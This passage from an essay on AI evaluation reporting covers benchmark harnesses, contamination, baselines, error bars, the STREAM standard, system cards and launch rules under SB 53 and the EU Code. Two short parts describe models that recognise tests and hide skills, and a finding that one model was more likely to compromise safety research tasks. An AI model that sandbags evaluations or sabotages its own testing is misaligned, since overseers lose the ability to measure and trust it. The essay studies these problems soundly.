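The simulation gives the most direct evidence but takes the most time and money. The forum suggests that a relative assessment is usually enough for models behind the leading ones, and that developers can move to the more demanding methods when it can't rule out a danger. A relative assessment based on a general benchmark may miss a narrow skill. The forum acknowledges that two models could do equally well on general tests while one is better at something an attacker needs. Open Philanthropy prefers to test the dangerous skill itself where possible, for example with a hacking test rather than a general coding test.

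### The setup behind the score

Even a valid test gives different scores under different setups. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

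The two setups used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasons privately before each move, and the standard harness discarded that reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from a record of its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

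Like OpenAI's products, its own harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. With this harness, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later tried both approaches on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

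| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Running the model at higher effort more than tripled its score with the standard harness but barely changed it with the adapted one. At low effort, the model scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapted one, so the effort level alone isn't enough to predict the score.

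ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted harness to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It now publishes both results with labels. A customer should probably care more about the adapted result, because it is closer to the product on sale.

Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other can mislead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, according to Faisal, about 11 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. If an advertisement put Astra's 100% from the other setup next to Fable's 81.2%, Astra would seem to lead by 19 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI relied on the 99.9% figure when it announced the arrival of artificial general intelligence with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize had published both of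 that model's scores on launch day and didn't regard either as proof of general intelligence.

A comparison can be unfair even when every model uses the same harness, because a bare harness most disadvantages models that rely on features it lacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface with fewer features. ARC Prize replied that it used a standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Both sides have a point, and publishing both scores seems better than choosing one.

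For dangerous skills, the best setup matters most because an attacker could build it. A developer that tested hacking with a harness that discards the model's reasoning could honestly publish a low score for a dangerous model. Open Philanthropy therefore wants evaluations to find a reliable upper limit on what a model can do within a given budget. The Frontier Model Forum adds that testers should distinguish a lack of skill from a refusal to answer. Refusals can lower scores even on harmless questions. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries at the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which cut its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

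### Questions the model has already seen

Suppose a model can really solve 60% of a type of problem, but 9% of the test's questions were in its training data and it has memorised all their answers. Its expected score is 9% plus 60% of the remaining 91%, or 63.6%. If 40% of the questions had been in the training data, the score would be 76%. The actual effect is usually smaller, because models don't memorise everything they read.

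Only the developer can search the training data for a test's questions, and in 2025 none of the 13 companies in the Index published a figure for how much the two overlap. A search for matching words can miss a reworded question or a web page that discusses the answer.

Outsiders can instead question the model. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns on each problem, looking for details they could have learned only in training. Another model judged how much new information came out. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions. In one case Gemini, given little more than a problem's ID, produced the exact code change and the lines where it belonged. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

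This method proves that a model has seen particular problems, but it doesn't measure the overlap across the whole test. A model may also have learned from a solution that it can't recite.

Overlap can also hide faults in the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the software's makers had added such a setting in about version 4.1, which indicated what the hidden tests would check. An equally good programmer who hadn't read the release notes would probably have failed.

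Test designers can prevent much of this by keeping questions private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports the best scores only on puzzle sets it hasn't made public. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. Open Philanthropy also wants testers to measure how much better models do on public questions than on private ones.

A gap between public and official scores is evidence, but not proof, that a model has seen material about the public test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% in ARC Prize's official result. The model may have seen material about the public games, or those games may be easier.

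### Something to compare the score with

Readers need a baseline, such as the score of a person or an earlier model, to tell whether a score is impressive or alarming, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion.

ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% is respectable compared with that average, though poor compared with 100%. The older ARC-AGI-2 is similarly ambiguous. Between 2 and 10 people attempted each puzzle and at least two solved it, so people as a group could solve every puzzle even if no individual could.

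ARC Prize's measure of efficiency also depends on which people are included in its human baseline. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it, leaving out those who failed. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run its own software while playing. ARC Prize warned against comparing the result of that experiment with those of its human testers, who had no such tools.

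*Humanity's First Exam*, a test known for easy questions, has 136 question families, each with one original and three variants. To set a human baseline, four people answered each original question without a calculator or the internet, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, so they seem to beat the average person.

But the human figure covers only the original questions, and the researchers kept only those that at least three of the four people answered correctly. Before this filtering, the human score was 80.3%. The researchers also chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, which probably lowers the models' scores. Both choices make sense for a test of surprising failures, but they make it hard to say whether people or models are better overall.

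There is also no human figure for consistency, the main subject of the test, because no one answered the same question several times. All four people were right on only 86 of the 136 original questions (63%). This figure isn't comparable with a model's repeated tries because it comes from four different people, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a careful adult would score 100%.

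A comparison with an earlier model works only if the testers ran both models the same way. In February 2026, Epoch AI substantially upgraded the software it uses to run SWE-bench Verified. Unless it also reran the older models, a newer model's higher score could come from the better software.

For dangerous skills, the most useful baseline is often a group of people working without the model. Suppose 30% of novices complete a simulated laboratory task with a model's help. This is alarming if only 5% can do it without the model, but much less so if 28% can. Open Philanthropy is often interested in how both novices and professionals perform, and wants them to have adequate tools, time, training and incentives. If the people without the model are bored or badly equipped, the model will seem more helpful than it is.

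### Getting the same question right every time

Two models can have the same average score and be very different to work with. Suppose each averages 90% on a 100-question test. The first always fails the same 10 questions and gets the rest right, while the second has a one-in-ten chance of failing any question. If a model has to answer a question correctly four times in a row, the first still succeeds on 90% of the questions, but the second succeeds on only about 66% (0.9⁴).

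Models' errors are partly random and partly repeatable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 is right on 91.2% of single tries. If its tries were independent, it would get all sixteen tries in a family right only 23% of the time. It actually does so 63% of the time, because it gets some questions wrong nearly every time and many others right every time. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right.

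A business can find a consistent failure in a short trial and work around it. An occasional failure is harder to handle because the model may pass the trial and then fail an identical task a week later.

Models that score similarly on a single try can differ widely in reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra led Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all sixteen tries had to succeed.

The five best models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure, which shows that models can score near 100% on single tries and still be quite inconsistent. The average doesn't estimate their reliability at everyday tasks, because the researchers deliberately looked for questions that models fail. Errors by the AI model that graded the answers explain little of the inconsistency. In an audit by another AI model, only 3% of the answers marked wrong were possibly correct.

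The measure a developer should report depends on how the model will be used. If a company wants a model to process invoices without supervision, it needs to know how often the model gets all of them right. A programmer who checks every suggestion can rely on the average success rate. A criminal trying to break into a network may need to succeed only once, so the average can make a model look much safer than it is. If a model finds a way in on 10% of tries, and the tries are independent, it has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20.

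### How much a score could vary by chance

A test uses a limited number of questions, so the model would have scored a little higher or lower with a different selection. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, on either side, so the score is compatible with a true ability from 76.5% to 83.5%.

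Suppose a rival scores 83% on the same test, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 1.8² + 1.7², or about 2.5 points. Dividing the 3-point lead by 2.5 gives a z-score of about 1.2. By convention, researchers look for at least 1.96, because two equally good models would differ by that much less than 5% of the time. A score of 1.2 is therefore weak evidence that the rival is better.

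But both models answered the same questions, and hard questions tend to be hard for both. A paired comparison accounts for this by subtracting 2 × r × 1.8 × 1.7 from the sum of the squared standard errors, where r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.35 points and the z-score rises to about 2.2, which makes the same 3-point lead fairly good evidence of a real difference.

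The reason is easier to see by counting questions. At 80% and 83%, the models answer 400 and 415 questions correctly.

| Outcome on 500 questions | No correlation | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 332 | 385 |
| Both wrong | 17 | 70 |
| Only the 80% model right | 68 | 15 |
| Only the 83% model right | 83 | 30 |

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which is better. With no correlation between the models' scores, their results differ on 151 questions and the better one wins 83 to 68, which could easily be luck. With a correlation of 0.7, their results differ on only 45 questions and the better one wins 30 to 15, a split that chance would rarely produce.

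Without pairing, the test would need nearly 1,300 questions before a 3-point lead reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Readers can't do the paired calculation from the two published totals alone, because it requires the results for each question or at least the correlation between the two models' scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers publish standard errors in their technical reports, along with paired differences and correlations when they compare models.

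Many developers' error bars, where they exist, are probably too small. The simple formula treats every question as independent, but tests often contain groups of related questions or several answers to the same one. GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% on *Humanity's First Exam* comes from 3,264 answers. Treating those answers as independent would give a margin of ±0.5 points, but Kelly and colleagues treated each family of four related questions as a unit and got ±1.5 points. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, cites a similar finding by Miller that properly grouped standard errors can be more than three times the simple ones.

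*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the score of 80%, the true standard error would be 3.0 to 4.5 points and the margin of error roughly 6 to 9 points.

Risk tests often have far fewer than 500 questions. One version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 22 of 48 hacking challenges, and the simple formula gives that score a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A test this small can detect a large increase in ability but could easily miss a moderate one.

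Even a correct standard error measures only the error due to chance. It doesn't account for the faulty problems that affect at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified, or for the choice of harness, which moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points. In these examples, chance is the smallest source of error and the easiest to calculate. Publishing error bars is useful, but a narrow margin doesn't show that the rest of the measurement is sound.

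### Tests that a model can recognise

All of these methods assume that a model acts in a test roughly as it would in ordinary use. If it recognises the test, it may try harder, behave better or hide a skill. A reader can then infer less from the score about how the model will act for a customer or an attacker.

The Frontier Model Forum warned in 2025 that developers may increasingly have to consider model abilities that undermine the assessments. Such abilities affect risk results more than ordinary capability results, because a model would gain more by hiding a dangerous skill than by doing badly at arithmetic.

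### What developers can do before launch

A developer can meet most of these requirements without having customers. Standard errors take minutes to calculate. Repeated tries take computing time, but *Humanity's First Exam* needs only six answers to each of 544 short questions. The developer has its training data long before launch, so it can search for overlap with the test questions while refining the model. It can also test the model with both a standard harness and its own. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, which a leading developer can afford.

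Human baselines take longer, but testers can often collect them before the model exists. ARC Prize tested its 500 people before it released the games. In a threat simulation, the novices who work without the model could start early, but those who work with it have to wait for it, and their part of the work is the most likely to delay a launch.

Developers can't fully establish before launch how well a test predicts ordinary work. For example, SWE-bench Verified had been in use for about 18 months when OpenAI abandoned it. Finding the best setup can also take time. OpenAI published its improved results for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 on July 29, 2026, about a month after it first gave selected partners access to the model.

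GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example of what benchmarks can miss. It did very well on many of them, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged that most user feedback was negative. Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make the new models pleasant to work with. Mowshowitz collected reactions rather than running a survey, so the balance of opinion is uncertain. Still, a benchmark with clearly stated tasks and one right answer for each would be unlikely to reveal that a model misjudges what users want.

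The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers study how people use their earlier models to help them design better tests for the next one. Readers can reasonably expect developers to publish the setup, the overlap, the baseline and the margin of error on launch day. Evidence that the scores match performance in ordinary work will usually have to come in a later update.

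## How much a report must say for others to check it

If a developer reports a sound test too briefly, outsiders cannot tell it from a careless one. The Foundation Model Transparency Index requires code and prompts, but few companies publish them, and most people would not want them published for a test about weapons.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) instead lists the facts outsiders need to judge a test, many of which a developer can give in a few sentences. The standard it sets out covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It applies to benchmarks but not to experiments in which volunteers attempt a task with a model's help. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies before publishing it.

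### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, and McCaslin and colleagues illustrate them with invented samples. Together, the samples form an entry for one test that looks roughly like this.

| Group | Criteria | What the report must give | Invented sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the scores that would be evidence for or against it, and an example question | Novices with about $15,000 try to make a dangerous pathogen |
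| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, and how graders marked the answers | 48 multi-part questions, with three graders who don't know whether a person or a model wrote each answer |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools and computing budget | The version released to the public, with 45 seconds per answer |
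| Performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error and results under other conditions | An average of 47.3% over 10 runs (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%) |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the test, or a reason for having no human comparison | 15 experts with up to eight hours each average 62% |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results | Staff have two weeks to discuss the results before launch |

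No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. A multiple-choice test needs no graders, so six of them don't apply. If it also has no human baseline, three criteria about the people who took part don't apply either, leaving 19.

In the sample, the model scores 47.3% and the experts average 62%. STREAM also requires results under other conditions, and the model reaches 63.7% when it has extra software, more time and five attempts, of which only the best counts. Without that second result, a reader would conclude that experts are clearly better than the model. The higher figure may overstate the danger, because a novice might not recognise the best of five answers, but a reader needs both figures to consider this.

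Each criterion has a minimum requirement and some further ones. A report earns one point for meeting the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. On the criterion for margins of error, a report that gives a score only as "47.3%" earns nothing. Adding "95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%" earns half a point, and also giving the number of runs earns the full point. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns the full point on every criterion.

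STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer that fully described a terrible test would earn full marks. The description would give readers enough information to see that the test was terrible.

The rule that everything must be in one document is more debatable. Under this rule, a developer that uses a public benchmark has to repeat the human scores from the benchmark's paper. This saves readers from searching, but it penalises companies that spread their evidence over several documents. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, notes that Google did this for Gemini 3 Pro, with a model card, a separate safety report and a supplement on methods. Samadi thinks such a set may be clearer than one long report if readers can navigate it easily. That seems right, provided that all the documents come out by launch.

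### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had co-written STREAM, used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of them graded the entry separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

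| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risks | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

These shares are generous because they count a half point as a criterion met. Reed and colleagues found only eight criteria that any company had fully met for any test. Another eight were at best partly met, and seven were missing from all three reports.

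The companies also left out different things, and each could have improved its report by including what another had reported. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory problems. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learned that it had improved but not how capable it was. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. Even so, learning that Gemini was about as good as an expert would leave most readers with a very different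 level of concern than learning only that it was better than the last Gemini.

The format of a test's questions can hide progress from one model to the next. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could hardly have mentioned SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after its report, but it could have warned that the easier format might not separate the two models.

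Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts anyone could look up or for a workable plan.

No report gave an example question for any test, a full account of elicitation, or a clear statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. One of STREAM's samples illustrates the last of these with a developer that tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks. Without such a commitment, a developer can always find a reason afterwards not to worry about a high score. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't explain how it would combine the results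 into a verdict.

Reed and colleagues graded companies against a standard they had helped write, which didn't exist when the companies wrote their reports. They acknowledge that others could reasonably grade some criteria differently. The low marks are therefore better evidence of what information readers lacked in 2025 than of carelessness by the companies. Reed and colleagues picked unusually detailed reports, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse.

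### System cards in 2026

Reports have grown since then, but outsiders still struggle to check them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, compares the card with four of Anthropic's earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on the company's own testing software or very large computing budgets, and others on settings that customers can't use.

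According to Simula, OpenAI and Google have similar problems, and Anthropic gives more information than either about competitors' results and about test questions that leaked into training data. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about such leaks, so a company's reports can become less informative even as they get longer.

Simula's most serious complaint is about emphasis. The card includes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test it. Simula's researchers thought Anthropic had played down this finding beneath a reassuring headline, and they saw comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. STREAM's rule that developers must connect their conclusions to particular results would help more than a checklist of required figures.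 The card already includes the figure, but the rule would require Anthropic to explain why such a large increase didn't change its overall view.

The Free Systems project found that readers can't easily compare one company's model card with another's (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*). The project tried to fit the most useful parts of each card onto something the size of a Pokémon card, and found that companies often run different tests. When two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different tools, subsets of the questions or levels of reasoning effort.

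A short summary is useful only if it gives the setup along with the score. Free Systems' card for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 99.9 on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The label beside it, "human-relative efficiency", doesn't name the harness, although ARC Prize found that Astra scored far lower with the standard one.

*Evaluation Cards*, a much larger audit with similar findings, covers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the public record lacks at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same kind of result, the records included 16.6% of these settings for the outside parties and none for the developers. Software collected many of these records from other databases and may have missed settings that some developers published, but the difference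 is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

The same audit found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so most published scores have no other score to be checked against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

### Whether a long report is a good report

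A report needs enough space to describe its tests, but a long report can still leave out much of what others need to check them. A company can't properly describe six biology tests in a few paragraphs, and Google, which prefers short cards, did worst in the STREAM comparison. Anthropic's Claude 4 report ran to 124 pages, yet even its best-described test met less than half of the applicable criteria.

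STREAM calls for a modest amount of text. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template that covers the facts common to all the tests and includes a form to fill in for each one. A developer with six tests might need 10 to 15 pages, depending on the length of its answers. Most of the 319 pages in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cover other matters, such as coding skill and alignment.

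Few people can read that much. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 cards totaling roughly 476,000 words, and the system cards among them averaged about 30,700 words. At 240 words a minute, reading one such card takes about two hours, and reading the whole collection takes about 33 hours. Zvi Mowshowitz, who probably reads these documents as closely as anyone outside the companies, admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that at 319 pages a reader has to "say 'okay sure'" and skip things. The next card also passed 200 pages, and his review of it, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, focused on what had changed. Developers could make new cards much easier to review by listing the changes themselves.

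Samadi read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and concluded that "length can create its own opacity". Samadi thinks a reader should be able to follow the steps from a test result to a claim about danger, then to the safeguards, and finally to the danger that remains. These steps are fairly easy to follow in Meta's report on its Muse Spark model. Meta reported that the model was probably high-risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards, then explained why it considered the remaining risk acceptable with them, so a reader can disagree with either step.

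OpenAI's report on GPT-4o, by contrast, gave a verdict that is very easy to remember. It rated the model's overall risk "medium" because persuasion, the category with the highest rating, was rated medium. Samadi worries that readers will remember such a label and forget the tests behind it. This is one person's close reading, not a measurement, but it fits the other evidence. A very short report is a bad sign, but length alone doesn't show that a report is good.

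### Reasons to withhold detail

Developers have respectable reasons for leaving things out of a report, and the best is safety. A full account of how testers got a model to explain a dangerous procedure is also a set of instructions for doing the same. Even a bare result can be harmful if criminals can use it to work out which model is most helpful and least protected. Developers also want to keep test questions out of future training data. A company that has spent heavily on methods for bringing out a model's best performance may not want to share them with competitors.

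Developers tend to leave out much more of a report than these reasons cover. The number of questions, the margin of error, the graders' qualifications and the average expert score would be of little use to a terrorist or a competitor. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single example question carries far less risk of leakage into training data than publishing a whole benchmark. One example from Anthropic's 33-question test would be 3% of the total, and Anthropic could drop it from later scores.

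The usual way to handle details that really are sensitive is to tell different people different amounts. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes three levels.

| Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the method in outline, the models tested, an example question, the main results and the study's limitations |
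| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | A full description of the threat, detailed methods and interpretation, and the techniques used to raise the model's performance |
| Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses in the model, training data and private test questions |

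The public level includes one example question for every benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belong to the Forum, yet none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded, all published within about three months of the proposal, included an example question. Security concerns can't fully explain the omission, because the companies' own association had already judged that a redacted question was generally safe to publish.

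The harder dispute is over elicitation. Many experts told the Frontier Model Forum that developers should publish their techniques, but there wasn't enough agreement for the Forum to put them in the public level. It suggests developers could instead publish how many hours they spent and general facts, such as whether the model had tools. STREAM requires much more for full marks, including the data used for any extra training and, if possible, examples of the prompts. A reader who knows only that staff spent 200 hours on elicitation can't tell whether they spent them well. But a prompt that reliably gets around a model's safeguards shouldn't be public while the model is on sale, so the Forum's caution on this point seems justified.

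A more basic weakness of tiered reporting is that the developer decides what goes in each tier. The Forum also lets the level of detail depend on the result. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the developer may publish little more than an overall risk rating. Some of the experts the Forum consulted want the most openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders should be able to check such a claim. Withholding details about dangerous models makes sense for security, but it means that the public learns least about them.

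STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. For example, the institute could read the prompts and confirm that the testers seriously tried to draw out the model's abilities. Readers would still have to trust the institute, but they wouldn't have to rely on the developer's word alone. This works only if the institute receives the material early enough to read it properly before launch.

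### A minimum for launch day

No official minimum exists yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the US standards agency's draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* tells them to define what they want to measure before they start and, if they adjust the test as they go, to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This is good advice for developers too, who should mention every prompt they tried, including those whose results they don't report.

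Together, these standards suggest that a launch-day report should give the following for each risk test:

- the skill that the test measures and the danger it bears on
- the number and format of the questions, with one example, redacted if necessary
- how people or software graded the answers
- the exact version tested, how it differs from the released one, and which safeguards were on
- the tools, number of attempts and computing budget, and any changes to the procedure along the way
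- the score, with its margin of error and the number of runs
- a human or other comparison, with a reason if there is no human one
- the result that would have changed the company's conclusion
- what the company withheld, why, and which outside body has seen it

The report should also state the overall conclusion, any serious disagreement among the staff about it, and how long they had to consider the results before launch. For an ordinary capability test, such as one of coding or mathematics, the developer does not need to state the danger or the threshold. It also has much less reason to withhold the setup, because publishing the prompts from a mathematics test would not help anyone build a weapon.

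An entry like this would usually fit on a page. McCaslin and colleagues wouldn't consider it complete, because several items meet only the minimum for their criteria, so the company would still have to publish a fuller version later. Most of the missing detail would be nearly as useful a few weeks after launch. But the company has to write down what result would have changed its conclusion before testing begins, because by launch it already knows the model's score.

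## What counts as a launch in company policy and in law

Suppose a developer's staff start using a new model in January. A few business customers get access in March, the public gets a preview in April, and the developer declares general availability in June. A report published in May would meet a deadline set at general availability but miss one set at any of the three earlier stages. Companies and legislators have picked different stages, so two developers can both keep their promises even if one publishes months later in its model's rollout than the other.

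### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later refinement. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

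The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The bill defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is primarily for developing or evaluating the model. This definition applies regardless of whether anyone pays, how many people have access or what the developer calls the release.

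A smaller frontier developer's report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company, but it needs no test results. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and anything else it did to follow its safety framework. A system card that includes all this counts as the report.

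SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A company can therefore comply without publishing results on coding, harassment or leaks of personal data. Leaving out coding scores probably does little harm, since developers publish those anyway. But SB 53 doesn't help a business find out whether a customer-service model leaks personal data.

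Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They choose their own danger thresholds, and the transparency report only has to summarise assessments made under the framework, so a company that promises little has little to report. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

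Internal use doesn't count as deployment, because no third party has the model. But a large developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office. They are confidential, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

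Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skips its report faces no fine under it. Even for a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue. A developer that expects an early launch to earn more than the fine could find it cheaper to pay than to wait, though a public fine would also hurt its reputation.

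### Deadlines in Europe and New York

In the European Union, a more detailed report goes to a regulator. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, before it places a model on the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. In the report, the company explains how it identified, analysed and reduced the model's systemic risks, a category that includes large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control.

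The Code lets a company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. That is about three weeks, roughly as long as Google took to publish its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the Code, the regulator at least has the company's reasons for going ahead in the meantime, whereas Google's users had neither the card nor the reasons.

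Little of this material has to reach the public. Under the Code, a company has to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive details. It needn't publish one for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. One good reason for this is that a regulator can read about a weakness in a model's safeguards without criminals learning how to exploit it. But a company could meet every European deadline without publishing a report for its customers there to read.

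The deadline also depends on where the company releases the model. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, notes that companies have sometimes released new models later in the EU and UK than elsewhere, or not released them there at all. If Americans get a model in March and Europeans get it in June, the AI Office may not receive a report until the model has been in public use for three months.

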